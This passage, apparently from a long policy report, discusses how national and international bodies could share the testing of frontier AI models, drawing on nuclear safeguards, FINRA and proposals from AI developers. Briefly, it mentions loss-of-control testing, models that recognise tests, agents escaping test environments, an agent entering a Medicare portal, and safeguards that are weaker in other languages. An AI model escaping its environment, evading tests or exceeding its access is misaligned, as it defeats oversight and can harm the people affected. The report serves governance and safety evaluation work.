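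The government held a separate inquiry. The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) found that regulators such as NISA knew they needed to revise Japan's guides in light of the IAEA's standards, but mostly failed to do so. Japan had meanwhile helped write the IAEA's standards on earthquakes and tsunamis. The same inquiry's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* lists a NISA deputy director-general as a member of the commission that oversees the standards. So a government can help write good international standards without applying them at home, and the same could happen with AI.

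#### The new regulator

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012 and took nuclear regulation away from the economy ministry. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* reports that an IAEA team praised the new body's independence in 2016. The team also asked for better inspections, and this time Japan changed its law and introduced a new inspection system in 2020. The advice was probably easier to follow because the Fukushima disaster had made reform popular.

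The IAEA sent another team to Japan in January 2026. Japan's ambassador, Kaifu (2026), said in a statement on the *Nuclear Safety Review 2026* that the team had observed "a highly independent regulator". This is the reviewed country's own summary, but readers can check it against the full report, which the regulator has posted (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026).

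### Counting plutonium

Safeguards work differently because inspectors can measure nuclear material directly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each country declares its material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors check the accounts that facilities keep by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and analysing samples. They also check seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved material between visits.

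The basic calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a facility starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 210 kg left. If inspectors find 209 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong.

The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material matters using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which includes likely losses during manufacture. The IAEA aims to detect within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

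Even with a countable material, it is difficult to verify that none is missing from a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and frequent checks of smaller amounts.

Inspectors cannot find an undeclared facility just by checking a country's accounts of its nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. Detecting a violation does not guarantee that anyone can stop the country responsible. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium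 more often than it had declared. North Korea refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### What an "IAEA for AI" could mean

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, which would inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their deployment. The IAEA does not have this combination of powers over nuclear power plants. Its safeguards inspectors have rights of access but do not judge whether a reactor is safe, while its safety reviewers need an invitation and cannot shut a reactor down. OpenAI's leaders were in effect proposing an international body with the powers of a national safety regulator, and nuclear power has no such body.

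Belfield's proposal also draws on both systems. An international agency would harmonise and monitor countries' AI rules, and only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. The threat of losing chips would give the agency leverage that the IAEA's safety reviewers lack. Chips are also easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting countries control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

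A safety agency modelled on the IAEA could start by advising and reviewing the national bodies that governments already have. A safeguards agency would need something to count, and the usual candidate is compute, the processing power used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for using compute. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips. Computing operations can also be counted, which the European and Californian thresholds depend on.

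Those thresholds, though, currently rely on figures that developers report themselves. Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use, but this alone would not tell them whether it was training a model or simulating the climate. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training. Meters built into the chips would be better. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

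Compute also differs from plutonium in ways that better metering would not fix. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner's stock 8 kg short, but copying a model removes neither the original nor any chips. The compute needed to produce a dangerous ability can also fall as training methods improve. If it halved every year, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 1.25 × 10^25, far below California's threshold. Even an accurate count of operations would not replace testing the model.

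The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards in every member state except the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which open only selected civilian facilities to the IAEA. The United States and China are both among the five, so an AI treaty that copied this arrangement would exempt the countries where most frontier developers are based.

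## Dividing the work between national and international bodies

In aviation, medicines and nuclear safety, several institutions divide the work. People who propose an "FDA for AI" or an "IAEA for AI" usually picture one institution doing most of it.

| | Aviation | Medicines | Nuclear safety | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | ICAO sets minimum standards; national authorities write the details | ICH agrees guidelines; each regulator adopts them | The IAEA writes standards, which bind plants only where a country adopts them | Legislatures and developers; the Network advises on test methods |
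| Who tests | Manufacturer, under the authority's supervision | Drug company; regulators recheck data and inspect sites | Operator, in its safety case; the regulator assesses it | Developers, government institutes, private evaluators |
| Who decides | Authority of the country that registers the aircraft | National regulator, or the European Commission | National regulator | Usually the developer |
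| Who checks the regulator | ICAO, which publishes scores | WHO and partner regulators | Foreign regulators, by invitation | Nobody regularly |
| What crosses borders | Aircraft, certificates and the evidence behind them | Medicines, application files, inspection reports | Joint findings and review reports, but not licences | Models on release day, and some test results |

In the three older sectors, international bodies agree on common rules, the company behind the product does or pays for most of the testing, and a public authority decides whether people may use it. Countries share rules and evidence fairly readily but rarely give up the decision. When they do, it is usually in an easier case than a new frontier model would be, such as a visiting aircraft, a familiar type of drug, or a medicine authorised for EU countries that share a legal system.

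Frontier AI departs from the pattern in two ways. A model usually reaches foreign users before the evidence about it reaches their governments. Government institutes also run many tests themselves, whereas drug regulators mostly examine tests run by the sponsor. The second difference may be justified. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) cites a comparison of nine auditing regimes, which found that public bodies tend to do more of the testing and judging where risks are high and information is sensitive. According to the same comparison, too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient.

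### Five questions for each task

"Testing for cyber risk" is too big a job to assign to one body, because someone has to set the requirement, design the test, run it, interpret the score and decide what to do. Governments should take these tasks one at a time and ask:

1. Does the task need classified knowledge? If so, give it to a national body with cleared staff.
2. Does the risk cross borders? If so, agree on at least a minimum standard internationally.
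3. Does local language or law change the answer? If so, have people who know them write and grade the test.
4. Would a second test add assurance? If so, pay for one, with a different team and setup.
5. Who has the staff and the access? Give them the task, or help a better-placed body to acquire what it lacks.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that much of the work of developing biological tests requires no security clearance, because a test can measure, for example, how well a model helps with laboratory troubleshooting. For the parts that are secret, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest sharing methods only among institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence. Four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the UK and the US) already do so through the Five Eyes alliance.

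*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) compares nine policy areas by whether harm spills over to other countries, whether companies can exploit differences between rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to act, and whether national systems need to work together. It identifies model evaluations and incident monitoring as strong candidates for international work. The case for international work on reducing bias is weaker or mixed.

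Duplicating an evaluation helps most when the method is new and the second team could plausibly get a different result. If two institutes run the same public benchmark with the same prompts and settings, they mostly confirm that the software works.

Deciding who should build a test is difficult because developers usually have the most expertise and the best access, but also gain from a favourable result. An institute can build the test itself, which is secure and independent but expensive. It can also work with hired outside experts, or give grants to independent groups, which encourages new methods but makes quality harder to control. A developer can still do the work when a test needs very deep access, provided that someone else can check it.

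When a task requires secret information and concerns a risk that crosses borders, the solution is usually to split it further. One country can keep the test material while several agree on what counts as a dangerous result and what that country must tell the others. Each government should decide for itself how much risk to accept. Adan, Guest and Araujo regard that decision as more a question of values than of evidence, and would leave it outside the Network's scope.

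### Four ways for two institutions to work together

Assigning a task to a national body leaves open how closely that body should work with its foreign counterparts. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk et al., 2025), a policy brief from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, sets out four options for the EU AI Office and UK AISI.

| Option | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration: solve a problem as one team | Little is sensitive, and neither body can do the work as well or as quickly alone | Test a released model together |
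| Coordination: adapt separate work so that it fits | One body has a skill the other needs, and results must be compatible | Agree on who evaluates which models |
| Communication: share information without expecting the other to change | Both gain from common knowledge | Pass on incident reports |
| Separation: work independently | Information is secret, priorities differ, or joint work costs more than it is worth | Test an unreleased model for national security threats |

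The two bodies can use several options for the same subject. For risk thresholds, the brief suggests that they jointly research how to measure a risk and align their methods, but still set different thresholds to suit domestic priorities. In the Kestrel example, Countries A and B would probably have reached the same token limit this way.

The brief is less convincing on specialisation. It recommends coordination where information is not very sensitive. But its main example of a strength worth relying on is UK AISI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, which are among the most sensitive. The brief partly addresses this by suggesting that the two bodies align the less sensitive parts of such tests.

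It also says little about how developers would react. A company might volunteer less information to UK AISI if it expected all of it to reach a regulator in Brussels, so any agreement between the two bodies should specify in advance which kinds of information they will share.

### What to share and what to withhold

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers the same problem for the British and American institutes, which have better access to leading developers than the rest of the Network does. Sharing information helps other institutes avoid repeating work and makes it easier to agree on standards. But developers may stop cooperating if their secrets spread, and a leaked test method could show an attacker how to get dangerous help from a model.

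Under Thurnherr's procedure, the institutes check whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, they should share it with the whole Network. If either is clearly yes, they should withhold it for now, except perhaps from particular allies. They should decide uncertain cases individually.

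The institutes should share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, capability forecasts and results for models already on the market. They should normally withhold test results for unreleased models, access to those models, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers.

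The rule on results before release is the hardest to accept. It protects developers, but when a model launches everywhere on the same day, a foreign government learns of a danger only after its own citizens can use the model. The testing institute could reduce this problem by telling partner governments a few days before launch that Kestrel had taken over the network in three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens, without explaining how. Even this result could move markets or attract attackers if it leaked, so the institute should probably share it only with governments that have agreed on how to protect it.

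In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED, 2026), Canada's AI safety institute, part of the ministry ISED, proposes giving different audiences different levels of detail. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted governments would get more, and the developer would get the detailed findings it needs to fix a weakness. The institute would let evaluators send working jailbreak methods securely to other Network members, a more open approach than Thurnherr's case-by-case one.

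Countries can also share more through bilateral agreements. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed to exchange information on frontier capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Such agreements are quicker to negotiate, but they leave other members dependent on their own relationships for information. They also depend on what the institutes can test, and requests like the one the White House reportedly made in September could limit that.

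### Specialisation among the institutes

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, advised members to use their comparative advantages, but said it was too early to assign fixed roles because most institutes were only months old. Their budgets were also very unequal. CSIS put most at around $10 million a year and UK AISI's at about $65 million.

Members have since specialised somewhat. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists guidance that individual members have written. Singapore wrote about testing whole applications, Canada about disclosure, and France about what to test first when resources are limited.

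Specialisation is less comfortable in the Network's joint tests, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in all three exercises with published results, held between November 2024 and July 2025. For the exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. A lead institute then ran those tasks, and they were scored with instruments the leads had designed.

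The records do not show Canada running a model in any of the exercises either, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. They also do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. But an institute that has written tasks without running a model may be unable to repeat the test when a new model is released. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work.

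Specialisation is also risky for the countries that rely on the specialist. If UK AISI became the only institute able to run a certain biological test and then lost access to American models, nobody could replace it quickly. Each specialised test therefore needs a second institute that has run it at least once.

### Four tests and how to divide them

#### Cyberattack ability

A test on a simulated company network requires no classified knowledge, although a test based on secret weaknesses in a real power grid would. Cyberattacks cross borders easily, and the attacker's language hardly matters. Scores depend heavily on the test setup, so a second test is valuable.

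The Network should define terms such as "hardened" and specify how testers report token limits. Two institutes should then test each model on separately built networks. National security agencies can keep their classified tests, but should tell partner governments whether a model has crossed the threshold. Each government then decides how to respond.

This is the closest of the four to current practice, because several capable teams already test for it. The shared definitions are still missing, as is any published requirement that the NSA tell allies what it finds.

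#### Help with biological weapons

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) gives biological weapons as an example of misuse that could threaten many countries, so all of them have an interest in the results of tests for this misuse. Scientists can do much of the work of designing these tests without security clearances. But a finished test set may contain detailed questions and answers about making a weapon, and every extra copy could leak.

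One institute with security-cleared biologists should therefore hold the questions and run the test, and a second should be trained to take over. UK AISI is an obvious candidate for the first role, given the progress the Oxford brief describes. Other governments could receive an account of how the testers made and validated the questions, a general description of the questions, and possibly some invented examples, as ISED recommends for such datasets.

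Having partner governments check the institute's interpretation of a test is safer and cheaper than having them repeat the test. Their biologists could read the model's answers at the institute and say whether they agree that the help was dangerous.

#### Safeguards in many languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 75 harmful requests, each in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but gave 35 in 375 attempts across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did both the translation and the grading, so errors in either may account for some of the gap.

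The Network's multilingual exercise also used human reviewers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Both sets of tests used models well behind the current frontier, so the size of the gap in today's frontier models is uncertain.

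The exercise also showed why local reviewers matter. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. In Japanese and Korean, they avoided a direct refusal, which would have been impolite, so a grader expecting a plain "no" could misread the response. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation was not enough. In the later exercise on agents, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reported that automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

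The Network should agree on the categories of harm and the scoring rules, while institutes with native speakers write the prompts, run them and grade the answers. Where national laws differ on what a model may say, each country can add its own questions. The shared categories still matter to every country because a criminal anywhere can use translation software to exploit a model's weak safeguards in Swahili.

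#### Loss of control

Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop or correct it. Testing for this requires few state secrets but unusually deep access, including to versions that the developer uses only internally. The developer has that access, but it also has the strongest interest in a reassuring result. An institute from the developer's home country, or an outside evaluator, should therefore carry out the tests inside the company.

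Duplication is more useful here than in the other three cases, because the methods are immature and a model that recognises one test may not recognise another. Several teams should use different methods, and the Network should compare their findings but not choose an official test yet. An international body should also collect reports of agents escaping their test environments. These incidents are uncommon, so a single country may see too few to notice a pattern.

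### Common standards or national variety

One argument for common standards is cost. CSIS, whose report Microsoft funded, warns that proving a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions would be inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. If ten governments each tested a model for the four risks above, they would run 40 tests. If two teams tested for each risk and shared their results, they would run eight. Another argument, from the United Nations University (UNU), is that aligning national law with international technical standards lets governments with little regulatory capacity avoid building complex structures themselves.

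Companies can also take advantage of differences between rules. *AI regulation*, a study of competition between regulators, describes companies that comply, look for a way round the rules, or leave the market. A frontier developer could not avoid the EU's AI Act by moving its headquarters, but it could launch later in Europe or choose the most lenient evaluator the rules allow.

But a common standard can also spread a mistake. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes stop duplicating each other's work, and of strategies that become harder to correct once many bodies share them. If ten governments had adopted Country A's limit of 10 million tokens, all ten would have cleared Kestrel, and their agreement would have looked like strong evidence that it was safe. Country B found the danger in the original example because its rules were different.

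*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes to identify advantages and disadvantages of centralising. For evaluation, the balance depends on how quickly people would notice an error. If a common reporting form omits something important, its users will soon complain, but a weak test can go unnoticed for much longer because it produces reassuring scores. Governments should therefore standardise definitions, version numbers and reports fairly strictly. For tests, a minimum that evaluators may exceed is safer than a single fixed method. The minimum needs an expiry date because a token limit that seemed generous when it was set may be far too low six months later.

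### Signs of a bad split

A table with risks as rows and testing bodies as columns is the quickest way to find risks that each body has left to the others, because their rows will be empty. Harmful manipulation is close to being such a risk, since only the EU's Code of Practice covers it.

The same exercise works for methods. The Network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not cover safeguard testing, agents, propensity or human uplift studies. This is a reasonable limit for a first document, and the Network plans to cover agents next. But the guidance omits most of the methods needed for the four tests above, so someone has to be responsible for each omitted method in the meantime.

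Repeating a test is wasteful when the second result could not change anyone's decision. France's institute advises evaluators to decide beforehand which results would alter the next step. If a government would respond the same way whatever its own benchmark showed, it should accept a partner's score and spend the money on a test that nobody has run.

The last sign is a result that nobody outside the testing body may see. Some results must be kept from the public, but another agency or a cleared foreign official can still check them. The NSA's benchmark has no published arrangement for such checks.

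## Choosing the bodies that set standards and run tests

Once the work is divided into tasks, governments still have to choose a body for each one. In the United States alone, a testing institute (CAISI), a security agency (the NSA), a new regulator and an industry body could all plausibly write the standard for dangerous hacking ability. Governments should compare the candidates on expertise, access to models, independence, speed, legitimacy, and power to act on a bad result, though none does well on all six.

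### Four national candidates

| | Government institute | Security agency | Statutory regulator | Industry-funded body under public oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UK AISI, CAISI | NSA | EU AI Office | FINRA, in finance |
| Expertise | Good at testing, but developers can pay more | Best knowledge of secret threats | Varies; may start from nothing | Can match industry pay |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By law | By membership terms |
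| Independence | From developers, but not from ministers | From developers, but has its own use for hacking tools | Strong if the law protects it from ministers | Depends on who pays and who sits on the board |
| Speed | Days or weeks per test | Up to 30 days under Order 14409 | Slow to write rules | Quick to update rules |
| Legitimacy abroad | Fairly good if it publishes its methods | Low outside close allies | Good if its procedures are open | Low if developers run it |
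| Power to act | None | None under the order | Fines and orders, sometimes a veto | Fines and expulsion, if the law makes membership compulsory |

An institute without legal powers has to stay on good terms with developers, because they can refuse to give it access to their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and to stop them.

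Australia plans to create a regulator. After an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal in June, the government announced in November that it would require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations, according to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026). The government expects to legislate in early 2027 and has not yet specified the penalties.

A regulator with power over releases can also misuse that power. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Anthropic's Fable 5, yet only Fable 5 ran into export controls, and asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic. Because of the risk of misuse, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

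*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, would keep the regulator but limit its discretion. The regulator could go beyond its published standards only when they had not kept up with an imminent threat, and a court would promptly review its actions. It could never lower its standards below a level already set. This rule suits safeguards better than test methods, since some tests turn out to be useless and a regulator should be able to drop them.

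### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes making CAISI permanent by law. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. It would measure what a model can do, test its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them.

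CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine developers periodically, including the models they use internally. Federal law would then override state laws on the same risks, such as California's.

The blueprint also sets a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the limit is 30 days, CAISI can finish two evaluations in that time, and five developers each submit a model. Three of the developers could then release their models without a finished evaluation.

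In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint provision by provision and calls the result "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Khan suggests that a missed deadline should bring a short extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also doubts the need for private assessors, which make sense when a government faces more assessments than it can handle. There are only about five frontier developers, so CAISI could do the work itself, though Khan accepts that this could change as versions and internal uses multiply. The most urgent criticism is that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI's methods existed, neither system would be working.

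OpenAI defends its approach by arguing that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise, not "a single institutional gatekeeper". The export controls on Anthropic show why a company might fear one. But publishing a finding that a model helps people make biological weapons does little good once the model has been released. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all favoured a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. OpenAI's June blueprint had not gone that far.

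### How FINRA works

Several of the proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets.

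American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so expelled firms have to give up that business. Fees depend mainly on a firm's revenue, staff and trading volume.

FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers must treat their clients. It files them with the SEC, which usually invites public comment before it approves or rejects them. The SEC can also change the rules itself and remove FINRA's directors.

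FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its enforcement staff bring charges. If a broker contests a charge of overcharging clients, a FINRA hearing officer and usually two people from the industry decide the case. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, at an early stage of one case, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could ban a model on its own would probably face the same objection. Its government overseer would therefore need to know enough about frontier models to review the ban, and the SEC has little reason to employ experts in relevant fields such as pathogens.

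FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a former head of enforcement who says that FINRA's fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. Using only public information, a consulting firm found at least 13 that qualified. The consulting firm advises securities litigators, so it has some interest in finding problems.

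### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

An article in Lawfare traces the idea of a FINRA for AI to a proposal its author made in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization" with industry funding and federal oversight. The idea became prominent on 14 July, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published his own version.

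Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes an American standards body with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Most of the money would come from the industry, partly so that the body could afford good staff and enough computing power. It would work like this:

1. The body chooses benchmarks and thresholds. A model that meets them is "Frontier-class", whichever country it comes from and whether it is open or closed.
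2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a Frontier-class model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

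The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, and eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. If the risks became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Benchmarks measure ability directly, unlike computing thresholds. But if benchmark scores determine which models need further testing, someone has to run the benchmarks first, and that will usually be the developer.

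The proposal quickly gained the endorsement of Microsoft's chief executive, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Kahn also reports criticism from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who wants a precise plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing and wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the body's standards.

Hassabis expects the compulsory stage to follow quickly once the tests work. The history of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which Google also cites as a model, suggests otherwise. The corporation and its predecessor wrote voluntary rules for power grids for decades. The rules became compulsory in 2007, after a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people and Congress passed a law. An AI body's rules might also stay voluntary until a disaster.

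### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The plan did not get far. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

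According to a Chinese-language summary by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the federal plan stalled because the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed an executive order that the White House had drafted. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would share the work with CAISI, which some thought lacked the resources to do enough testing. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round.

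*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the reports do not set out enforcement powers. This is the largest difference from FINRA. A developer that disliked the Authority's rules could leave and keep selling its models, and no agency like the SEC would approve the rules or hear appeals.

By early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch. The need for such a body had become more urgent because the Accord's six signatories must each hire an external auditor by 31 December. The first auditors will probably start work before the Authority can certify anyone.

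### Capture by the industry

The main objection to an industry-funded body is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations article, likens this danger to the situation in credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities.

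Developers can capture these bodies by means other than money. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google would help define which problems count as AI problems. Khan adds that developers who supply the methods and measurements shape what counts as dangerous, even when a public body signs the final document.

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian competitor Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Large companies can afford long tests more easily than small companies can. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would also closely resemble a cartel if rivals agreed on it without a public authority taking part.

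One reply is that industry funding need not make a regulator weak. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which still refuses to approve some of their products. However, the FDA's authority comes from Congress, and companies cannot stop paying when they dislike a decision. Another reply is that a government institute can rarely match what developers pay their staff.

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could work if its founders built in several protections from the start:

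- **Separate money for separate jobs.** Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Developers would fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations.
- **Funding tied to access.** Each developer would commit money and model access together for several years, including access to internal models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.
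- **Rules for secrets.** The body would decide in advance which findings to publish, which to give only to the developer, and which to classify.
- **A profession of evaluators.** Stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules would stop people from treating the job as a step towards a developer's payroll.
- **Modest claims.** The body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, not a single test score, and call its early results provisional.
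- **Seats for outsiders.** Allied governments and public-interest groups would have places on it, along with protected funding for tests of matters such as privacy.

The first protection answers the objection most directly but is the hardest to arrange, because neutral money would have to come from governments, which have their own interests, or from foundations, some of whose donors may own shares in AI companies. Tying funding to access seems easier, and it would fix a weakness that UK AISI and CAISI both have. Certifying processes is sensible for models that change every few weeks, but the body would also need test results, because the 737 MAX showed that a manufacturer can go through an approved process and still produce a dangerous aircraft.

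### Why the writer of a standard should not be the only judge

Order 14409 lets the NSA help set a threshold and judge models against it. The body Hassabis proposes would similarly write the tests, run them and, in the compulsory stage, decide which models had passed. The Federation of American Scientists worries that no outsider could catch the NSA's errors, and that concern applies to such a body too.

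In the Kestrel example, Country A's officials believed that 10 million tokens per attempt was enough. If the people who chose that limit also judge the result, they will see Kestrel's ten failures as good news about both the model and their standard. A separate judge has no reason to defend the limit and is more likely to ask what happens at 100 million tokens.

A body that both sets the threshold and decides whether a model crosses it can adjust the threshold to get the result it wants. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so a model that is very good at hacking could be useful to it as well as dangerous. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision, but with a classified benchmark there probably wouldn't be any.

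The case for having one body set standards and run tests is that whoever wrote a requirement usually understands it best, and adding a second body takes time. The FDA tells companies what evidence it wants and then judges that evidence. But its guidance is public, companies can take the agency to court, and European reviewers could examine the aducanumab trials and reach the opposite conclusion. So an authority can reasonably do both jobs as long as someone else has the evidence and the standing to disagree. For the NSA's benchmark, a panel of scientists with security clearances could fill that role by retesting some of the models. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and let intelligence officials inform the tests but not write them.

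### International candidates

Even a well-designed American body would have trouble gaining acceptance as the arbiter of international standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept one funded by industry. The international alternatives would probably be more acceptable, but most have very little power.

| Candidate | What it would do | Authority it would need |
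|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Write definitions and standards for managing AI | A law or contract that refers to its standards |
| OECD and G7 | Collect comparable reports from developers | Members' agreement; national laws to make reporting compulsory |
| UN scientific panel | Summarise the evidence for all governments | It has a UN mandate, but would need access to unpublished test results |
| A certifier of jurisdictions | Check whether each country regulates AI well enough | A treaty, and trade laws that penalise uncertified countries |
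| Institutes acting under a treaty | Audit developers and pause dangerous work | A treaty giving them access and powers inside member countries |
| Manchester Compact | Commit governments to shared principles | A political agreement |

#### Bodies that write and report

In ISO and IEC, national standards bodies draft standards by committee and vote on them, which typically takes about three years. In about a year, AI models went from failing all of UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises to solving most of them. The ISO/IEC process therefore suits vocabulary and management rules better than test methods. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, and a company can be certified without anyone testing how well its model hacks. Developers also help write these standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the joint ISO/IEC committee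 on AI among the bodies OpenAI takes part in.

In 2023, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now publishes developers' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow it. This makes companies easier to compare, but answering is voluntary and the OECD does not test whether the answers are true.

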